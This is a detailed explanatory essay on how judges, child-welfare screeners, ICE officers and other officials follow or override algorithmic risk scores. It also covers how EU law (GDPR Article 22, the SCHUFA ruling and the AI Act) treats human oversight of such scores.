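Judges who reject more than half of the recommendations to detain might seem to be ignoring them. But at the exact point where the recommendation changes from release to detain, the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points. Defendants just above and just below that point are almost the same, so something the judge sees on the page is changing about one decision in seven. The override rate can't show this, any more than an agreement rate can. (The printed score changes from 5 to 6 at the same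 point, so the drop combines the effect of the score with that of the recommendation, which are the two things that Albright managed to separate in Kentucky.)

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

It is harder to tell whether those overrides help. A judge who jails almost everybody will have little misconduct among the few people she releases, even if she judges risk poorly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

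Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 16 percent of those she releases miss court or commit a new offense. The researchers compare that rate with the rate expected if the court had instead released the 80 percent of defendants with the lowest risk scores. If the second rate is 14 percent, the judge's discretion added 2 percentage points of misconduct. Because the release rate is the same in both cases, a judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the tool would show no difference in misconduct, even if she prefers a stricter or looser cut-off than the tool's designers.

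But the 80 percent with the lowest scores include people this judge detained, and no one knows how they would have behaved if released. It would be wrong to assume that they resemble the people she released, since she presumably had some reason to treat them differently.

Random assignment of judges gets around this. The court runs day and night with judges on rotation, so among people arrested at about the same time, chance largely determines which judge they see, and every judge sees much the same mix of defendants. If one judge releases practically all defendants with scores below some cut-off, the misconduct rate among them is the rate for the whole group, including those whom stricter judges would have detained. Where no judge releases nearly all of them, Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate within the group, fit a straight line, and extend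 it to a release rate of 100 percent.

This gives an average misconduct rate of 13.8 percent for the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and 14.7 percent for all defendants. Repeating the calculation at many cut-offs produces a curve that shows the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. Each judge's actual record lies above or below that curve.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 percent of the usual rate. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*. In the draft, they also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is nearly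 30 percentage points either way.

The result does not depend much on that straight line. Extending it only as far as the most lenient judge, and assuming the best or the worst about everyone beyond that point, still leaves at least 87 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm. If the researchers had ignored random assignment and made the same best and worst assumptions about every detained person, the possible range would have been 0 to 98 percent.

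They point out that releasing everybody would have lowered the court's misconduct rate, from 15.9 percent among the people judges released to 14.7 percent among all defendants. But these rates are per released person, and judges released only 83 percent of defendants, so releasing everybody would have increased the number of people with misconduct from about 13 to nearly 15 per 100 defendants.

In Dane County, by contrast, the tool on its own did worse than the judge. This may be because the two studies treated cut-offs differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations as they stood, which would have required cash bail in 36 percent of cases, compared with the judge's 25 percent. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still make more errors if its cut-off is too strict. The Dane County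 judge may also have been one of the better judges.

As in Boston, a better algorithm would have helped less than better use of the existing one. Angelova and colleagues tried a more sophisticated machine learning model and found that it lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points, a sixth of the increase caused by the judges' overrides.

### What the better judges do differently

Luck explains only part of the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split the period in two and found that a judge whose early cases predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point higher than the algorithm's averaged 0.69 points higher in the later cases.

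The estimates for single judges are noisy, so the researchers separated those who very probably did worse than the algorithm from all the rest. The first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points on average, and the second lowered it by 1.5. Judges in the second group overrode the tool just as often as the others, for defendants with similar scores and records. They had no more experience, and their sex, race and politics made no significant difference. Police work was the only background that mattered, with former officers 25 points less likely to be in the second group.

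The remaining factor is private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the data that the tool also used. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. In fact, the better judges did better than their predicted decisions would have, and the other judges did worse. So whatever the model could not capture, such as details in the file or impressions of the case, helped the better judges and misled the others.

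The weaker judges were harder on people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, though neither detail helps much in predicting risk. They were easier on people whose files listed aggravating factors, which are more useful for predicting it. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and what defendants could afford to pay, and less to race.

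The better judges also required money bail less often, by about 10 percentage points, and were more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. If supervision and treatment keep people out of trouble, part of these judges' advantage may come from that help and not from knowing whom to release. The tool's simulated results include no more of this help than the average judge provided.

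News of other cases also distorted the weaker judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was charged with homicide or another serious violent crime. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Yet the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, mostly because they detained more people whom the tool rated as low risk. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. The better judges showed no such reaction.

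Angelova and colleagues see this as a mental error: a vivid recent event makes similar ones seem more likely. Albright suggests it could instead be self-protection, because a shocking crime draws attention to lenient judges and makes the next mistake more damaging to the judge who makes it. The two explanations call for different remedies, since training might correct the mental error, but a judge who is worried about bad press has no mistaken belief to correct.

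### Whether judges have other aims

All of this measures judges only by misconduct among the people they release. A judge who knowingly accepts some extra risk for a good reason, such as keeping a parent with their children, would look unskilled.

Angelova and colleagues reply first that the law in this city does not allow such reasons. Judges are explicitly instructed to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who pursues other goals therefore still does worse at the assigned task, though not necessarily because of poor predictions.

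They then test several of the goals a judge might have. The results are similar when only violent offenses count, as they would for a judge who cared about violent crime and not about missed court dates. Weighting each offense by its estimated cost to society raises the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm from 90 to 91 percent. There is little sign that judges give up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them did produce smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to misbehave, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. To check whether judges favor certain kinds of defendant, they also compare decisions within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

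This is a good answer to objections about goals that follow those categories, but a weaker one for goals that vary from person to person. For example, none of the categories would reveal a judge who is lenient with people who are about to lose a job or who care for a sick relative. Still, such leniency would have to be very common to explain why so many judges do no better than chance.

Imai and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to the tools as much as to the judges. A risk score predicts what someone will do if released without bail, not how much difference bail would make. Some high-risk defendants would commit another crime with or without bail, and for a few, time in jail could make matters worse. In principle, a court should restrict only people whose behavior the restrictions would change, and they may not be those with the highest scores. An override that looks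 like a misjudgment of risk could therefore be a correct judgment that bail would do no good. Angelova and colleagues' method can't account for this possibility, but it also provides no evidence that any judge reasoned this way.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. This fits the idea that judges look for protection from blame when the public is watching more closely, since a release is hardest to defend in a campaign when the tool advised against it. Judges detained more people during those few weeks, but pretrial misconduct rates hardly changed.

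## Child maltreatment hotline workers and a miscalculated risk score

For more than a year, a software fault caused child maltreatment hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to see many incorrect risk scores. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been, so they could show which ones had been wrong when the workers saw them. Nobody could do this in the bail studies.

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a social worker to the family's home, or to screen it out. State law settles some cases, such as allegations of sexual abuse, and workers have discretion over most of the rest. They can look up hundreds of county data items on the family, including earlier child welfare cases and criminal records, but they rarely have time to use all of it systematically.

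In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that a child would be reported again within two years if the county screened the call out, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened it in. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. The county later dropped the re-report model because a high score did not necessarily indicate serious abuse or neglect, according to its human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

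The score is a prediction, but the tool also makes a recommendation. If any child's foster care score is 18 or higher, the tool displays a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, workers can still screen the call out if a supervisor approves.

### What workers did with wrong scores

Some scores were wrong because the database queries that fed the tool sometimes returned zeros where the family's records held other values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score on the worker's screen with the corrected score for 11,802 reports between August 2016 and December 2017. It excluded calls that the law required workers to screen in and families whom the county was already investigating. A 2022 paper with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) repeated the analysis with regression models and a slightly different sample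 of 10,946 reports. In that sample, 53 percent of the displayed scores were too low, 24 percent were too high and 22 percent were exactly right. Most errors were small, with about one in ten larger than five points. But 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the mandatory flag did not show it.

The tool changed which families the county investigated. Before it arrived, workers screened in 65 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the flag and 61 percent of the others. Afterwards the rates were 77 and 49 percent. (In the 2020 paper, the first group's rate rose similarly, from 58 to 71 percent.) The total number of investigations changed much less, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators.

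Yet workers did not simply follow the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of those whose score was correct or too high. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. The county offered the family services in more than half of the screened-in reports with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other screened-in reports in this range. Even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low, workers screened in families who should have had the flag about as often as families who had it.

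The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers screened in 66 percent of all reports that displayed the mandatory flag, but 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake. This nine-point difference is the most direct measure of how much less often workers followed a wrong recommendation. However, the fault created only 41 false flags in the 2022 sample, so the 57 percent figure has a margin of error of about 15 points.

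In the 2022 analysis, workers also seemed more likely to screen in a report with a false flag than a similar report without one, and investigations of falsely flagged reports seemed less likely to lead to services. Because there were so few cases, Fogliato and colleagues treat this as only a hint of automation bias. It is compatible with the 57 percent figure, since workers could have followed false flags less often than correct ones but still more often than they should have.

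### Catching an error or relying on other facts

This looks like selective following, the ability that most of Angelova and colleagues' bail judges seemed to lack. Workers could draw on the call itself, which the tool never used, and on the family's history, which the tool was supposed to use but sometimes read as zero. They could still see the correct entries in the original records, so the fault had in effect turned information they shared with the tool into private information. Many of them had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that people hired later would necessarily do as well.

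But workers could correctly override a wrong score without noticing that it was wrong. A worker who had heard an alarming call and read a long case history might have screened in the family without paying much attention to the score. Nobody recorded what workers would have decided without the tool, so it is impossible to calculate a switch rate or tell whether workers corrected a score or ignored it.

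The fault also was not random. Among reports with the same corrected score, those with an understated displayed score had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in, and about 2.8 times the odds of then leading to services or a reopened case. The fault therefore tended to hide the histories of families who were at even higher risk than the corrected score suggested. This helps explain why workers identified these families. It also means that the comparison can't show how the same worker would have treated the same family with a correct score, though it does show that workers weren't following the displayed score blindly.

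It is also hard to tell how much of the change after August 2016 came from the score. When families qualified for the flag, workers screened them in at about the same high rate whether or not it appeared. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that having the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool affected decisions even when the score was wrong.

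De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether explaining the score would have helped. The tool displayed only the score. A list of the facts behind it might have exposed the fault, because a worker would have seen "no previous cases" beside the name of a family with several. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

### Racial disparities

Overrides can also change how a tool affects different groups. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the county's actual decisions with a hypothetical rule that would screen in every child with a corrected score of 15 or higher. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison using the displayed scores.

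| Share screened in | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: Black children | 52.5% | 61.8% | 71% |
| Cheng and colleagues: white children | 41.2% | 52.8% | 51% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: reports with a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: other reports | 59% | 53% | 51% |

In both studies, the racial gap would have been larger if decisions had followed the score alone, at 20 points instead of 9 in the first and 15 instead of 9 in the second. Using updated data from the county, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* that this result held, although some minor results changed.

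The tool had little effect on the gap, which narrowed from 11.3 to 9 points in Cheng and colleagues' data and stayed at 9 in the other study. Workers prevented only an increase that would have occurred under a policy the county says it has never used. They did this without treating the score differently for Black families. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers responded to changes in the score in much the same way for both groups, unlike the Kentucky judges, whose uneven responses widened racial gaps.

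Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 call workers and supervisors in 2021 to find out how they made decisions. Workers considered each report as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one worker who looked at criminal records only for signs of drug abuse, because a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If a score gives weight to old records and Black parents have more of them, discounting those records will narrow the racial gap in decisions.

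A narrower gap may not be fairer, since a real difference in danger to children could justify some difference in investigations. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted repeat reports and foster care, the outcomes its designers had chosen, better than workers did. They argue that workers were trying to achieve something else, so their disagreements with the tool were not necessarily mistakes. But neither outcome directly measures harm to a child, and the study can't show whether the workers' decisions protected children better.

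### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tried to measure harm directly in a trial in a large Colorado county. The trial used a similar tool from some of the same developers, which scored the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years from 1 to 20. The score was based mostly on the family's past involvement with child welfare and not at all on the new allegation. It came with no flag or recommendation.

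In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports and screen in about 30 percent. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores either shown to the team or hidden. A child kept the same assignment if someone reported the family again. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

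Teams with access to the score did not investigate more families or more of the children with high scores. Both with and without the tool, teams were about equally likely to investigate at every score. Someone measuring uptake by whether decisions moved toward the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Yet children in the group with visible scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries over the following months, a fall from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the difference in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

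The improvement seems to have come from better choices about whom to investigate. Among children whom the teams screened out, those in the group with the tool later had less harm on the index. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, and one that large would arise by chance slightly more than one time in twenty. The county investigated none of these children, so the most likely explanation is that teams with the tool were better at recognizing which children were safe. When teams with the tool did order an investigation, investigators found an injury on 11 percent of children, compared with 6 percent without the tool.

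Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. Notes from the meetings partly support this. Teams with the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The changes in wording are small, though, and Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, would have reminded teams to think about history.

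Their explanation also accounts for why teams didn't investigate more children with high scores. A high score means that a child is at high risk of foster care, but it doesn't show that another visit would help. Imai and colleagues drew the same distinction for bail. The county had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score within the previous year.

The county could not test whether always following the score would have worked better, because the law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history and does not justify one for others. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favored the rule. Teams with the tool did slightly better than the simulated rule, but the difference could be due to chance.

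They also considered a rule like Allegheny's mandatory flag. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so forcing an investigation might have helped them. With the tool, their later harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule had much less room to help.

### Measuring harm to children

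These results rely on hospital records, which measure maltreatment only indirectly. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that maltreatment diagnoses are rare and greatly understate how often it happens, so they also counted injuries, emergencies, avoidable emergency room visits, self-harm and assault, and exposure to drugs. Any one of these can happen to a child in a safe home, but they argue that an unusually high number of several kinds together is more suspicious. They chose the six measures before the trial, but did not decide then how to combine them. A simpler count of relevant visits fell by 13 percent, and a difference that large would arise by chance one time in ten.

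Parents who fear investigation might avoid doctors, which could explain fewer hospital visits as well as better health could. However, the total number of hospital visits did not fall significantly, which is evidence against avoidance. Grimon and Mills also excluded the first 30 days after each report because an investigation can itself lead to a medical examination.

The result may also rest on very few children. About 1.5 percent of children without the tool had index scores in the worst 1 percent for the whole trial, compared with 0.6 percent of those with it, a difference of about 20 children. Scores in that worst 1 percent ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average, so having 20 fewer such children could account for most or all of the improvement in the group's average. A few chance events could therefore have changed the estimate considerably. The result still matters,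 because preventing extreme harm is the main purpose of the service.

The findings on race are even less certain. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than others when teams didn't have the tool, and this gap disappeared when they did. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills also found that differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others were smaller when teams had the tool, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported them as highly significant because of a software error.

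The trial found no significant change in foster care placements or repeat reports. It was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements, and Grimon and Mills consider repeat reports a poor measure because they depend on who is watching the family. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, with 4,752 reports in Northampton County, that did find fewer later reports of maltreatment. Supervisors there received a risk score along with the usual case records and, unlike the Colorado teams, acted in line with it. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest.

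## Officials who rarely disagree, and when the law treats a score as a decision

Bail judges and child welfare workers often went against their tools' recommendations, but officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) almost never reject a recommendation to detain someone. Their tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, shows what can happen when an agency changes the recommendations and its staff keep following them.

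ICE has to decide whether to hold the people it arrests while it tries to deport them. The law requires detention for some, such as those with certain convictions. For the rest, officers consider danger and flight risk, as a bail judge would. Since January 2013 they have entered details from databases and an interview into the tool, which rates both risks as low, medium or high. At first it could recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of bond, or release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. An officer who disagrees must give written reasons, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

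ICE later removed two of these options from the tool: bond in February 2015, under President Obama, and release on June 5, 2017, under President Trump. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, even for people rated low on both danger and flight risk.

### After the tool stopped recommending release

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made shortly before and after June 5. The chance of release, including release on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. The officers and the people they arrested should have been much the same from one week to the next, so the sudden drop probably came from the software.

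Officers could have prevented this by overriding the tool more often. ICE had also cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman found that officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although an officer with a fixed view of whom to release would have disagreed with many of the new ones. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

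Before the change, the same officers had rejected well over half of the recommendations to release, so they were not following every recommendation. The mid-Atlantic bail judges, by contrast, rejected recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may follow detention recommendations so closely because they answer to their superiors, while judges are independent.

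When officials follow a tool this often, its designers' choices carry through to their decisions. ICE decided as a matter of policy to detain more people and did so by editing the software. It had not found that low-risk people were dangerous, and the tool still rated them as low risk. Kentucky's legislature also changed recommendations without changing risk scores, but by public statute. ICE officers and supervisors kept formal authority over every case, but much of the real authority passed to whoever chose the tool's options.

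Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores. The data also lacked demographic information, so the study can't show whether the change affected some nationalities more than others.

### The New York records

Records from ICE's New York office give more detail. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, a sworn statement for a lawsuit, analyzed 20,433 decisions there between January 2013 and September 2019. The table covers only people with low ratings for both danger and flight. (Subtracting the yearly totals from those for the whole period before June 6, 2017 gives the split within 2017.)

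| Period | People | Tool recommended release | ICE released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 41% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 54% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 23% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 42% |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 95% | 20% |
| June 6, 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0% | 3% |

The declaration attributes the fall in releases to the change in recommendations. But releases had already dropped to 20 percent in the five months before the change, when the tool still recommended release for almost everyone in this group. ICE must have rejected at least 79 percent of those recommendations.

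Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, trace the shift to February 2017, when new instructions required officers to treat all immigration violations alike. In New York, the override rate for people with a low danger rating rose from about 15 percent that month to almost 40 percent in May. On their account, the June update formalized what staff were already doing. A before-and-after comparison, from 40 percent released to 3 percent, therefore exaggerates the software's effect. The halving Hausman later found nationwide is a better guide because the method tests for a sudden change in June.

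The New York records also show that a tool can have an effect by making no recommendation. After June 5, it recommended detention for only a few of these 322 low-risk people. It left at least 271 of the decisions to a supervisor, and ICE detained 310 of the 322 without bond. An official who wanted to release someone could no longer cite a recommendation for release.

### When a tool is edited to match its users

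High agreement doesn't prove that people are deferring to a tool. They might have reached the same decision without it, or its designers may have changed it to suit them.

According to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), ICE officers overrode the tool's recommendation in 49,861 of 228,095 cases between July 2012 and December 2013, or 21.9 percent. The tool made no recommendation in 41,971 of those cases, and leaving them out raises the rate to about 27 percent. ICE then changed the scoring and the decision rules, and overrides fell to 7.6 percent in the first eight months of 2014.

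ICE presented the fall as evidence that the tool was working better. The inspector general objected that the agency was measuring whether recommendations matched the decisions officers would already make. ICE did not track whether the people it released on the tool's advice absconded.

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They argue that the Obama administration introduced it to nudge officers toward leniency, then kept editing it to reduce officers' objections. Officers objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, so edits that reduced objections tended to make the tool harsher. Koulish and Evans describe how the ratings for people with the same history rose from low risk to medium or high.

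Agreement sometimes changed without any edit to the software. In the year after the 2012 election, officers' objections to a single version fell from 30 percent to just over 15 percent. They rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. The override rate thus reflects the software, the political climate and how used to the tool officers have become.

Overrides of recommendations to detain were also rare under President Biden. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, an account of a 2024 inspection, reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 3 percent of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining. Staff had not adequately justified the override in 71 percent of a sample of those releases. But ICE skipped the assessment altogether for a third of the people it detained in 2023. The Newark and New York offices completed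 all of their assessments, while Houston completed 31 percent. Officers there said each field office could "do things their way".

### Polish job centers and Spanish police

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A computer calculated the profile from 24 pieces of information, including age, sex, disability and the answers to an interview. About two thirds fell into the second profile, which received the most resources. About 30 percent fell into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centers had little to offer them.

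Clerks could change the profile, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Most clerks lacked time to consider the result and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, investigated the system and went to court to get its questions and scoring rules.

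In many offices, this was probably deference. Elsewhere, the profile was only one part of a wider assessment, and some clerks adjusted results to what the unemployed person wanted. They could do this during the interview. To record someone's main obstacle to finding work, for example, a clerk had to match a spoken answer to one of 22 options, so a clerk who disagreed with the likely result could choose a different option instead of overriding it. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centers called profiling useless in their daily work, which suggests that many staff did not trust it. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament had not specified in law what data it could use, and the government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

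In Spain, a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner answers a police questionnaire. A system called VioGén converts her answers into a risk level, which determines her protection. At the lowest levels, officers check on her occasionally, while at the highest she gets an alarm button. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says officers can raise the level, but a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. A decade later, officials gave the same figure to The New York Times for an investigation that The Star carried as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

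*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, concludes from the 95 percent figure that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Spain's interior ministry replied, in a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, that the audit relied on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007. That is a reasonable objection to the audit's claims about women's experiences, but it doesn't affect the 95 percent figure, which comes from elsewhere.

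The figure still can't support Eticas' conclusion by itself. If officers would have chosen VioGén's level in 94 of 100 cases without help, and they kept it in 95, the system changed about one decision. If they would have chosen it in only 60, it changed about 35. Nobody has published evidence showing which is closer to the truth.

A judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, and The Star reports that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. If most women get these ratings, many of the deaths will occur among them even when each woman's risk is small, so the count doesn't show how often the system is wrong. It is more useful to know that 8 percent of women at negligible risk and 14 percent of those at low risk reported further harm. An officer who accepts a low rating without question will miss some of these women, but there is no evidence on whether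 officers would have recognized them without the system.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

How closely people follow a score also matters under European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The GDPR doesn't cover police work such as VioGén's, but a separate directive on law enforcement has a similar rule.

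Read literally, the word "solely" in Article 22 would exempt every tool that only recommends, since a person makes the final decision. Regulators closed part of this loophole early. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains that, under European guidelines, an organization can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a token gesture. But it adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

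The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in its SCHUFA ruling of December 7, 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. After one of those lenders refused a loan to an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The applicant complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, which took no action, and then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

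The Court interpreted Article 22 as requiring a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. As for its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

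The main argument for this reading was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, a bank employee's involvement could take that refusal outside Article 22. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, the company that calculates the score has to justify it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions, and the Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to determine whether a German law on credit scoring provided one. The Court later added in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025) that a company making such decisions must explain intelligibly how it actually used the person's data.

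Oddly, the ruling makes SCHUFA's legal duties depend on how other companies use its scores. The same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another.

### What evidence "draws strongly" requires

The Court did not set a required rate of agreement, and the overall rate would be a poor test. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, and 50 have scores below its cut-off. It refuses all 50, along with 300 of the other 950 for reasons such as unstable income. The bank's decisions match the score in only 70 percent of cases, yet a low score leads to refusal every time. The Wiesbaden court's finding avoids this problem because it concerns only people with low scores. An overall rate would also hide the pattern at ICE, where officers rejected most of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain.

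Even a refusal rate of 100 percent among low scorers doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. The bank might have turned down 45 of the 50 anyway because they earned too little. A court could compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as researchers did for bail, or check what staff decide when they can't see the score. The bank's rules may be simpler evidence. A court doesn't need statistics if the bank's credit policy forbids lending below a certain score or its software prevents employees from approving such loans.

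It isn't clear how much of this the law requires. Whether anyone at the bank would have considered other facts may matter more to the applicant than whether the score changed the outcome. On that view, a court should look for records of exceptions, the reasons for them and the time staff spend on each case, and should ask whether the employee had the power and the information to decide differently. By that test, a clerk who agrees with the score 99 times out of 100 is making decisions if they review each case properly, but not if they agree because a supervisor might object to an exception.

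In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would still be necessary to determine how much a human contributed.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The GDPR restricts decisions in which people play no real part. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén would fit the last category, though lawyers could dispute whether a weighted questionnaire is AI.

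Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", particularly with systems that give recommendations. It defines the term as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This is broader than the definition used for the studies above because it includes automatic reliance on a tool that is right. The requirement is hard to enforce, since awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. An agency could train its staff about automation bias,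 give them an override button and never check whether they reject bad recommendations more often than good ones.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the systems listed above, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

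Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan who studies government algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly cannot do. The rules then legitimize flawed tools, because an agency can defend a system it could not otherwise justify by saying that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person and not on the agency or the vendor. Koulu similarly worries that human oversight in EU policy may become "an empty procedural shell".

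Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

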